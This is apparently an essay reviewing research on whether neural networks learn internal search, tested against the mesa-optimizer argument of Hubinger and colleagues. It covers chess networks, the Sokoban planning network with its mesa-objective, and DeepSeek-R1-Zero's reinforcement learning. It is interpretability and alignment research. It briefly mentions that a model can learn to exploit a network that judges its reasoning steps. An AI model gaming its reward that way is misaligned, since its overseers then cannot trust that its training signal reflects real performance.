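AlphaGo Zero's raw network, which played its most probable move without search, reached an Elo rating of 3,055. The full system, which used search, reached 5,185. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games, so a gap of 2,130 points, taken literally, means that the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. But the raw network was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which used tree search to beat the European champion in 2015.

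Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess if the search happens only while preparing its training data. They had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these evaluations. The largest version had 270 million weights. To play, a short program runs the network on each legal move and chooses the one with the highest predicted value.

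The network solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions appeared in the training data, so it could not have learned to play well by memorization alone. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

Against other programs on the same site, it was rated only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that this rating is lower because people resign lost games while programs play on, because the two groups' ratings are hard to compare, and because programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, therefore avoid calling such networks grandmasters, and point out that nobody has tested them at the slow time controls of serious human tournaments.

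Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between their network and two systems trained by expert iteration, AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero. In the table, "best predicted outcome" means the program uses the network to evaluate the result of each legal move.

| System | Most probable move | Best predicted outcome | Tree search, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
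| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish | Not tested | 2,299 | Not tested |

Without tree search, AlphaZero was 478 points weaker and Leela 440 points weaker, even when the program still compared the predicted outcomes of all legal moves. That comparison is a very small external search that looks one move ahead. Playing the most probable move instead made AlphaZero another 215 points weaker and Leela another 126.

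When the transformer played people and programs on Lichess, it also had some help from hand-written code. One check kept it from accidentally repeating a position a third time, which would allow a draw. Another dealt with its tendency to play aimlessly in won positions. If the top five moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, and Stockfish agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice. Stockfish therefore did some of the searching in nearly won games, though this can't explain how the network reached those positions.

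More recent networks play better with less external help. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained a transformer of 191 million weights on games that Leela had played against itself with search. The network was rated 2,374 when it played its most probable move and 2,466 when it compared predicted outcomes, while the older transformer trained on Stockfish was rated 2,299 on the same scale. Choosing the most probable move used only one run of the network and about a 56th of the computation that the older transformer used per move.

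The new network also made Leela over 100 points stronger with its tree search running. Without search, when both networks played their most probable moves, it was 278 points better than an older Leela network of similar size. The two figures come from different tests and are only roughly comparable, but a smaller gain with search would make sense if the search had already been correcting some of the older network's mistakes.

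Programs that search are still far ahead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, although these are on a different scale from the figures above.

These results count against a strong version of the guess by Hubinger and colleagues that chess networks need a hand-written search at deployment to play well. They are less informative about the DQN agent in the original argument, because that agent would have learned from rewards, while these networks learned from the results of a search. Even if such a network had no internal search, one could still argue that training without external search would have produced internal search.

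### Training without search as well

Miłosz and colleagues came closer to this missing case by continuing to train a Leela transformer through games against itself, with no tree search in training or play. They had two reasons to expect an improvement. First, a move's share of visits in a tree search is only a rough guide to how good the move is for a player that won't search afterwards. Second, a network playing without search reaches different positions than it would with search, so it may have learned little about the positions its own mistakes lead to.

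Reinforcement learning can quickly make a policy too narrow. Once the network almost never plays a move, it gets no chance to find out that the move was good. The researchers therefore penalized departures from the original network's move probabilities by

Σ π₀(*a*) log [π₀(*a*) / π(*a*)]

where π₀ is the original policy, π is the new one and the sum runs over legal moves. If the original network gave two moves 70% and 30%, changing this to 80% and 20% costs only 0.03, while 99% and 1% costs 0.78. The new policy can change its favourite but has to keep considering the moves that the original network thought promising.

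About 2,000 training steps raised the network's accuracy on 100,000 puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9%, and on puzzles with a forced checkmate in four moves from 77% to 81%. Its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. The original network had ranked the right move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed. After the new training, the network solved none of the failed puzzles where it had originally given the right move a probability below about 5%.

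Without the penalty, the network got better at short checkmates and much worse at long ones. Its typical probability of producing a complete five-move solution fell to 7% of the original. So search-free training mostly raised the probability of moves that earlier training on search results had already made plausible, and it could even destroy some of what the network had learned from that training. These runs were short and started from a strong network, so they don't rule out learning chess from scratch without external search.

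### An exchange rate between training and search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much additional training can replace search at deployment. The experiments used Hex, a game in which two players place pieces on a board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved them at many points during training, and played the saved versions against one another. On the 9×9 board, Jones also varied the search in these matches from 1 to 512 nodes, where a node is a position in the search tree.

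For each tenfold increase in training computation, an agent could use about 15 times less computation in play and remain equally strong. This held until the search was down to a single node. If training computation increases by a factor of *k*, the search can therefore shrink by a factor of about

15^(log₁₀ *k*) ≈ *k*^1.18

The agents normally searched 64 nodes per move. Assuming that each node takes the same compute to evaluate, an agent with ten times more training could play equally well by searching about four nodes. To play equally well from a single node, it would need *k* times more training, where *k*^1.18 = 64, so *k* is about 34.

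Whether the additional training saves compute overall depends on how much the agent will play. If the original training took as much compute as a million moves with a 64-node search, the additional training would take as much as 33 million such moves. Removing the search would save 63 of the 64 node evaluations on each move, so the agent would have to play about 34 million moves to make up for the additional training. An agent that plays only a few thousand games would use less compute if it kept searching.

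Jones was surprised that training could replace search so easily, having expected that a given improvement would take much less computation in play than in training. Jones's explanation is that search in play has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions across all the positions that might come up. This is the difference between direct and amortized optimization. But the networks trained with a 64-node search throughout, so the additional training included much more external search. The exchange rate therefore measures how much computation it takes to move search from deployment into training, and does not cover training without search.

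The exchange rate between training and search may also differ in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes later experiments with Connect Four and Pentago in which playing strength grew with training computation much as it had in Hex. These results support Jones's findings about training, but the experiments did not test the exchange between training and search.

### What playing strength cannot reveal

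Chess networks with and without an internal search can behave the same way and get the same rating, like the two maze agents described earlier. Even if memorization is ruled out, a network could be using search, heuristics, or a mixture of the two.

Moves that seem to require deep foresight may not involve any search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) gives an example from a game between Leela and Stockfish. Leela was losing but built a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the opponent cannot break through. An earlier version of the Chessformer network assigned a probability of 92.8% to the only move that draws and rated a draw the most likely result. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated its position as easily winning, as it continued to do for over 100 moves. The network can't have reached its evaluation by searching more than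 Stockfish, so it presumably recognized the type of position.

Puzzles are also an imperfect test of playing strength. The transformer trained on Stockfish solved 95.4% of them, against 95.6% for AlphaZero with tree search, but was 171 points weaker in the tournament. A network that Miłosz and colleagues trained only on puzzles made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost roughly 260 points of playing strength. A puzzle is guaranteed to contain something to find, whereas most positions in a game have no such solution and a tempting sacrifice may lose.

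Failures can also have more than one explanation. The transformer's wandering in won positions could reflect a lack of planning, but it could also result from the training labels. Ruoss and colleagues had labelled every position with a forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so training did not favour mate in three over mate in five. A network with an excellent internal search might also have wandered if trained on the same labels.

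Similarly, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that this transformer falls close to amateur level at Chess960, in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order. The pieces move as usual, so a hand-written tree search would still work. The drop suggests that the network relied heavily on patterns from ordinary chess, but an internal search could have used those patterns to evaluate positions.

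Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights fixed. Networks with 2 layers solved only 54.7% of the puzzles and networks with 8 layers solved 79.5%, but the benefit levelled off at around 16 layers. A network that looks ahead one move after another would need many layers, because each layer can build only on the results of earlier ones. But many layers also help a network combine simple patterns into complicated ones.

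Evidence about how these networks choose their moves has to come from their activations. Monroe and colleagues mention a study that found signs of learned look-ahead in a Leela network. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a later Leela network that, without tree search, won all five of its games against a human player rated above 2,100.

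## Do networks without a built-in planner learn to search?

Most of the chess networks described so far learned from the results of a tree search, so even clear signs of planning in their activations would not show whether a network can learn to plan without one. A small network that plays Sokoban is a better test because it had no tree search in training or play and researchers have examined its activations and weights in unusual detail.

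### A Sokoban network with no planner

In these experiments, a Sokoban level is an 8-by-8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there.

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in 2019. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained and released a copy with 1.29 million weights in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Its core has three layers of 32 channels each, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers at that square with those at neighbouring squares, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The network runs through all three layers three times per move and carries the stored numbers over to the next move. A small network at the end turns the result into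 an action.

The network was trained with model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusted the policy directly, without a model of the game. No hand-written code searched for solutions. Training ran for two billion steps on 900,000 levels, too many for the network to memorize. A typical 30-move solution takes 60 bits to store, so one solution per level would take 54 million bits, but the network's 1.29 million 32-bit weights hold only 41 million. The network also solves levels that were not in the training set.

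The design gives the network some help, because the stored numbers line up with the squares of the board and the repeated rounds let information spread from square to square. This is much less help than TreeQN gets from its built-in tree search, but it probably makes some ways of finding routes easy to learn.

### Gains from extra time

A search procedure should usually do better with more time, whereas a fixed rule that maps positions to moves should not. We can test this by making the agent stand still at the start of a level while the network keeps running. With six of these "thinking steps", the DRC solved an extra 4.7% of levels. The gain was slightly smaller with more steps, up to 16. The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels that the network solved only with the six steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have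 them.

Most of this ability appeared within the first 70 million training steps, or 3.5% of the total. After that, the benefit of thinking steps kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network learned better heuristics for the medium levels, so it needed less extra computation there.

The network also learned to get extra time for itself. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step slightly reduces its reward. It does this mostly at the start of a level. Giving it six thinking steps, during which it stands still, removed about 75% of the circles that began in the first five moves. When a circle was replaced with the same number of thinking steps, the agent went on to make the same moves it had made after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Walking in circles and standing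 still therefore seem to serve the same purpose.

*Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about these experiments, called the network a mesa-optimizer. One reader asked how anyone could tell that the network used the extra time to search, rather than to extract more complicated features of the current position, as a deeper network without memory would.

*A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends* describes a network that learned from solved 9×9 mazes. When it was run on a 33×33 maze, its answer improved over dozens of rounds. Its outputs suggest that it follows a simple procedure. The network marks the start and the goal as positive and every dead end as negative, and the marks spread along the corridors. The marks stop at a junction until only one of its corridors is still unmarked. If all the marks that reached the junction are negative, it becomes negative too. Eventually only the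 route from start to goal is positive.

This network needs more time in larger mazes because the marks have further to spread. It never compares routes, since these mazes have only one route between any two points. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is very limited. Improvement with extra time is therefore good evidence that a network builds up its answer over many rounds, but it is little evidence of how the network does so.

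The DRC's performance on larger boards is also suggestive but inconclusive. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its small final network, which works only on boards of one size, with a simple rule for reading the next action from the core. The core had trained only on 10×10 boards (including the outer walls) with four boxes, but it solved 59 of 480 levels that were larger in both dimensions. It needed 128 thinking steps for one large level. A good search procedure should generalize like this, but so might heuristics that depend only on nearby squares.

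### Reading plans and changing them

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas Bush and colleagues, examined the internals of a similar DRC agent trained for 250 million steps. They counted an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To test these requirements in turn, they looked for information that a plan would contain, watched it develop, and changed it to see whether the agent behaved differently.

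They guessed that a plan would consist of two labels for each square. One label gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square. Each label is up, down, left, right or never. The labels describe what the agent will do later, so the researchers could work out the correct ones only by watching the rest of the episode.

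They then trained linear probes to predict the labels. A probe is a very simple classifier that reads a network's activations. For a square with activations *g*, it gives each value *k* the score

*l*ₖ = *w*ₖᵀ*g*

and predicts the value with the highest score. The vector *w*ₖ has one weight for each of the layer's 32 channels, so a probe for five values has only 160 weights. Such a small classifier can't do much planning itself. The probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the board, which suggests that the network had computed the agent's future moves and stored them at the matching squares.

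When the researchers drew the predicted directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew over several rounds of computation, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel bidirectional search. In some levels, the arrows first showed a short route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one. In others, the agent switched a box to a different target. The arrows also became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 more rounds.

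A probe can only show that activations contain information about future moves. To test whether the network uses this information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ

This raises the probe's score for "never" by ‖*w*ₖ‖². They also added the vector for the right direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates for these interventions and for random vectors of similar size, on 200 levels of each kind.

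| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same with random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes a box along the long route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same with random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked only the beginning of the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest. In the examples they show, the arrows changed to form a complete path along the new route.

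They also examined the agent after every million steps of its first 50 million training steps. The more accurately the probes decoded the plan at a given point in training, the more additional levels the agent solved with five thinking steps. This correlation makes it less likely that the plans are a by-product of some unrelated process.

However, an agent can have a plan without having searched for it. A network could go straight from a position to a full sequence of moves, as an amortized model goes straight to an answer, and changing that sequence would still change its behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues made this distinction in 2024. They considered their evidence conclusive that a plan controls the agent's actions, but found "very little evidence" for search. They could not find several plans in the network at once, or any values for choosing between them.

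Their interventions did not always change the agent's plan. At each step they tried to change the direction of a box, and the box followed the chosen direction 43.7% of the time. At least one of the three alternative directions worked 77.8% of the time. The agent would not push a box against a wall if the box could then never reach a target. When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually returned to a better plan, which suggests that it keeps recomputing its plan instead of following one fixed at the start.

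AI systems have since repeated part of the study by Bush and colleagues. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) tests Station, a simulated research environment in which several AI agents run experiments and publish papers for one another. It reports that agents given the trained Sokoban network recovered 75.8% of the original study's findings on average, but not the finding that the network plans in both directions. Two other AI research systems recovered between 6% and 19%, mostly results about probes. This confirmation is not entirely independent, because the agents used the same trained network and one of the original study's authors helped create Station.

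### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filled many of the gaps in the earlier work (*Interpreting learned search*, later retitled *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). They examined all 96 channels of the 2024 network and the weights connecting them. They classified 59 of the channels as path channels, which represent the movements of boxes or of the agent. For example, a channel for pushing boxes down is active at every square from which the network plans to push a box down.

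Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store two plans for the same square. Suppose one box must move right through a square, and another box must later move down through it. A long-term channel stores the downward move until the first box has passed, and then the move transfers to a short-term channel. Together, the channels predict moves up to 50 steps ahead with high accuracy.

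To test whether the network depends on this memory, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by only 10.5% when they erased the memory of the other 37 channels, compared with 41.3% when they erased the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels.

The network builds the paths with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square, so that activation at one square can produce activation next to it. The first kernels mark short pieces of path at the boxes, the targets and the agent. Other kernels then extend each piece in a straight line or around a corner until it reaches a target or an obstacle. Some extend it forward, along the direction of movement, and others backward, which accounts for the bidirectional growth that Bush and colleagues saw.

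These kernels contain part of a transition model, which is knowledge of what each action leads to. They place activation on the square a move would reach, and produce negative activation for impossible moves, such as moving into a wall. But the network works out paths for each box separately instead of simulating complete future boards as a chess program would, and each layer has its own version of the plan.

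The network also needs a way to abandon bad paths. In one test level, a path grew backward from the target to a junction where it could continue straight or turn. The kernels for straight lines have larger weights, so the straight branch dominated at first. Further along, it turned a corner and hit a wall. The wall produced negative activation, which spread back along the branch and weakened it at the junction. The other branch then became dominant and met the path growing from the box. When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, this correction failed and the network planned a path through the wall.

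If several paths remain possible, short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so a small initial advantage grows until only one direction remains. In a level with two equally good paths, both were active at first, but one soon disappeared. When the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero, both paths stayed active. They found the same kind of competition in networks from four other training runs.

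This is much stronger evidence of search than a readable plan. The network holds alternatives at once, extends them, rejects some because of obstacles and chooses among the rest. However, Taufeeque and colleagues call their account partial, and they could not label 21 of the channels. Those channels seem to matter more on difficult levels and may contain heuristics.

The study also shows that even a good probe can be misleading. The earlier probes gave weight both to the path channels and to channels that were only correlated with the plan. Directly changing the box-movement channels produced the intended action 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% when using the probe to intervene. For the agent's own movement, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%.

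### Does the network have an explicit objective?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their work shows "agentic mesa-optimizers exist". In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they call the Sokoban network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, but say only that it has "sort of a value function". Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires both a search over options and an objective explicitly represented in the system. The network meets the first requirement fairly well, although it works with pieces of paths instead of listing complete plans.

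The second requirement is harder to assess because the Sokoban network doesn't have a separate function for scoring plans, as a conventional planner does. The same activations hold both the path and its score. Targets add positive activation and obstacles add negative activation. Both spread along the path, and the network selects the direction with the strongest activation. The activations therefore partly serve as a value function, which estimates how good each action is.

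But the path channels don't give the value of a path in terms of the training reward. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a longer path should have a lower value, but the channels don't record length. The network favors short paths because of how it builds them. If one open route is 6 squares long and another is 10, pieces of path growing at the same speed will usually connect along the shorter route first, and that route then suppresses the other. An experiment confirmed this by making the agent choose the longer of two routes.

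The network also calculates an explicit estimate of future reward, because the training algorithm needs one. The researchers think the network probably calculates this estimate by counting the active squares in the path channels after it has formed a plan. If so, the estimate doesn't help choose the plan and isn't the objective the network uses to plan.

Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer therefore depends on how strictly we read "explicitly represented". It probably doesn't qualify if there must be a separate objective that scores the options, because part of its preference exists only in the speed and direction in which paths grow. It does qualify if activations only need to mark targets and obstacles and thereby determine which path is chosen. In that case, its mesa-objective also differs from the base objective, but the difference is harmless because the agent usually takes short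 paths anyway.

### The rewards were frequent

The Sokoban result does not show that sparse rewards lead to learned search, because the agent is rewarded for placing boxes even if it never solves the level. In the experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent gets +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for removing one, +10 for solving the level and −0.1 for every step. Bush and colleagues also used a training set-up similar to Guez's.

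These rewards make discovery much easier than in Montezuma's Revenge. They can also encourage the wrong behaviour, because pushing the nearest box onto a target earns a point immediately but may make the level unsolvable. The network has to look further ahead to earn the larger reward for solving the level. This may be why extra time helped so much on levels where the agent otherwise placed the first box too early.

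The result does support the adaptation claim. With 900,000 different levels, the network could not rely on a stored solution, and it learned a procedure that works out a new one for each level. The toy model by Hubinger and colleagues predicts this when there are many task instances. The result is also a counterexample to any general claim that gradient descent cannot produce search, although Vendrov made an exception for randomized mazes, which Sokoban resembles.

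We could test what sparse reward adds by training the same network on the same levels with only the +10 reward for solving a level. If it still succeeded, we could compare its internal paths with those of the original network. If it failed, that would probably be because it rarely found a solution to learn from, so the failure would not be evidence against the usefulness of planning.

### Other tasks and other designs

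Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, and in a Sokoban agent with a ResNet, a standard image network that has no memory between moves. The DRC's memory and repeated rounds may therefore not be essential for planning. But all of these agents play on small grids that they can see completely, and the researchers say it remains unclear whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

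*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on a foraging task, which is less like a puzzle. The agents had to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators in an arena of 96 by 96 squares, of which they could see only a window of 9 by 11. Each episode took place in a new arena. The reward was not sparse either, because it depended at every step on the agent's health, food, drink and energy. The policy network had a general-purpose memory of 512 numbers that did not correspond to locations on a map.

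The agents first explored in widening loops and later took direct routes back to places where they had found food. They preferred some remembered places to others, depending partly on how often they had eaten and whether they had met predators there. A network without memory did much worse. The researchers trained decoders on the first 75% of each episode to predict the agent's past and future positions from its activations, and tested them on the rest.

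Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this "planning-like behavior", which seems about right. An agent must remember where food is to return to it directly, but it could follow a remembered direction without comparing routes. A decoder may predict a future position because the agent is already heading there. In some of the experiments, the network was also trained to output its own position, which made it more likely to store spatial information. The behaviour is more flexible than wall-following, but this evidence cannot distinguish search from good memory combined with learned preferences.

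Networks also use many heuristics to solve some tasks that seem to require an algorithm. Arithmetic is one example, according to research cited in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025).

### Look-ahead in a chess network that learned from search

Leela's policy network lets us ask whether a network that imitates an external search learns to look ahead by itself. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version with 15 layers and 109 million weights, trained on games that an earlier Leela network had played with tree search. They ran it without search and looked for signs that it represents future moves.

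Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes signs of look-ahead easier to find. The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead when choosing the knight move, the h4 square should matter to that choice, although no piece moves there until two moves later.

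Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to the position that altered the best move, ran the network on the changed position, and copied its activations for one square into a run on the original position. In the tenth layer, copying the activations for the square where the third move ends typically reduced the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Copying those for the most important of the squares not directly involved reduced it only to about 37%.

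They also found an attention head, a component that moves information between squares, that often carried information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. This head has 4,096 connections between pairs of squares. In more than 10% of puzzles, removing the one between those two squares would reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Removing all the others together had a much smaller effect. A probe could predict the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when it read an untrained copy of the network.

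These tests show that Leela represents a good continuation and uses it to choose its first move, at least in the kind of puzzle Jenner and colleagues selected. The tests don't show that Leela searches, because the researchers followed only one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found information about the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves, although the signal for the seventh was weak. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made Leela choose the other, which suggests that it had considered both. Considering both lines is closer to search, but the result doesn't show how Leela evaluates them.

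The look-ahead also varied greatly between types of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found was very important when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, and much less so in other positions. Leela may have several specialized ways of looking ahead instead of one general procedure.

Even when the look-ahead finds the right move, Leela does not always play it. Sandmann and colleagues calculated which move the network would choose if its later layers contributed nothing. In many puzzles, the network would have played the correct move after an earlier layer but played a different one after the final layer. They repeated the tests by Jenner and colleagues on 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". The future moves were still present in the activations and still affected the probability of the correct move.

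The correct move in these puzzles was usually forceful, and 87.3% of the puzzles involved giving up material. Leela often chose a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that the later layers had learned a general bias toward safe play, so they changed the activations to reduce the effect of the opponent's threats on Leela's choice of move. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before.

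On the forgotten puzzles, the tree search that had produced Leela's training data gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so the network would have learned to play that move if the positions had come up in training. Imitating a search therefore seems to have produced both some look-ahead and heuristics that can override it. We would need to compare Leela with a similar network that never learned from search results to tell how much of the look-ahead came from imitation. The Sokoban network shows only that a network can learn to look ahead without imitating a search.

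## Where is the search in language models trained on sparse rewards?

The Sokoban network learned to search, but it received a reward for every box it placed. Language models that learn to reason are a closer test of the argument about sparse rewards, because many of them get a single reward after writing thousands of words.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, gives every possible next token a probability. A short program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Training starts with pretraining, in which gradient descent adjusts the network's weights so that it better predicts the next token in a very large collection of existing text.

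### A single reward for a long answer

In outcome-reward training, the pretrained model then attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics. The model writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought, and then an answer. It gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, however good the reasoning was. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

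The reward is sparse because a solution may run to 10,000 tokens, and the training algorithm receives only a signal of whether the final answer was right. A model with random weights would almost never get the reward. A pretrained model sometimes does, because its training text included many worked solutions. The people who wrote those solutions had already done much of the search that the discovery claim requires, rather like the human players whose recording helped Salimans and Chen's network get through Montezuma's Revenge.

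Training can only start if the pretrained model succeeds often enough. In GRPO, a common algorithm for this kind of training, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and answer *i* with reward *r*ᵢ gets the score

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The algorithm then makes the tokens in positively scored answers more likely and those in negatively scored ones less likely. If one answer out of 16 is right, it scores 3.87 and the others score −0.26 each. If all 16 are wrong, they score the same, so the algorithm can't favor any of them. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If it succeeded once in a million attempts, only about one group of 16 in 62,500 would contain a correct answer.

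### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to write

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model with 671 billion weights. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. The researchers gave the model no examples of good reasoning before this training and no rewards for individual steps.

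Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning steadily lengthened to thousands of tokens. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wrong" became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" was almost absent at first and became frequent only after about step 8,000, around the time the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

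A number puzzle shows what search looks like in text. Suppose the problem is to make 43 from 2, 5, 7 and 8, using each number once. A reasoning model might first write that 8 × 5 = 40, but that 7 and 2 can't make the remaining 3. It might then try 7 × 5 = 35 and write that 8 and 2 can't make the remaining 8. Next it might try (8 + 2) × 5 − 7, which equals 43. The text contains three options, an evaluation of each, and a choice of the one that worked.

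The failed attempts stay in the text, so later attempts can build on them, which isn't possible when answers are generated independently. DeepSeek-AI had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of training, answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The finished DeepSeek-R1, which had several further stages of training, scored 79.8% with single answers. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking. DeepSeek-R1 also used more tokens on harder problems, from fewer than 7,000 on simple competition problems to more than 18,000 on the hardest.

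The researchers had also tried external search. They split answers into parts, ran Monte Carlo tree search over the parts guided by a value model, and trained both the language model and the value model on the answers the search found. This is expert iteration, as in AlphaZero, but they could not get it to keep improving the model. Text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, so they limited how many continuations the search could try at each point, and the search sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a value model that could judge unfinished reasoning.

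Rewards for individual steps ran into similar problems. It is often unclear where a reasoning step ends or whether it is correct, and the model can learn to exploit a network that judges steps. DeepSeek-AI warned against concluding that either method can't work. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero succeeded without them, so external search over reasoning steps is not necessary for learning from this kind of sparse reward.

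### Does the training create search or amplify it?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero may have learned to check its work and backtrack during reinforcement learning, or it may have learned this in pretraining and then come to do it more often. DeepSeek-AI acknowledged that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematical reasoning, including many answers by OpenAI models that people had posted on the web. To reduce the possible influence of this text, the researchers also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It then scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-following version. Qwen2-Math-7B could still have learned about backtracking from people's writing.

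Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for amplification. They used a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its expected pass@*k* on that problem is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to zero. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) rises from 3.5% to 40%. But the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from 99.7% to 50%, because the trained model no longer solves the second problem.

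Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as *k* grew. With 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more of the problems on one mathematics benchmark before reinforcement learning than after it. The original model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could already have written them.

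Lucky guesses can inflate pass@*k*. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On the AIME, the original model produced at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

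Drawing 256 answers and keeping a correct one is an external search if something can recognize the correct answer. On this interpretation, RLVR amortizes that search by training the model to produce in one attempt what it used to find in many. But a single attempt can also become a longer search, in which the model tries several approaches in the same text. Pass@*k* doesn't distinguish amortized search from search within an attempt, because it depends only on whether the answers are correct.

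Several replies questioned whether a fall in pass@*k* shows that the model has learned nothing new. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposed counting an answer only if its reasoning is also correct, and argued that by this measure the training encourages correct reasoning.

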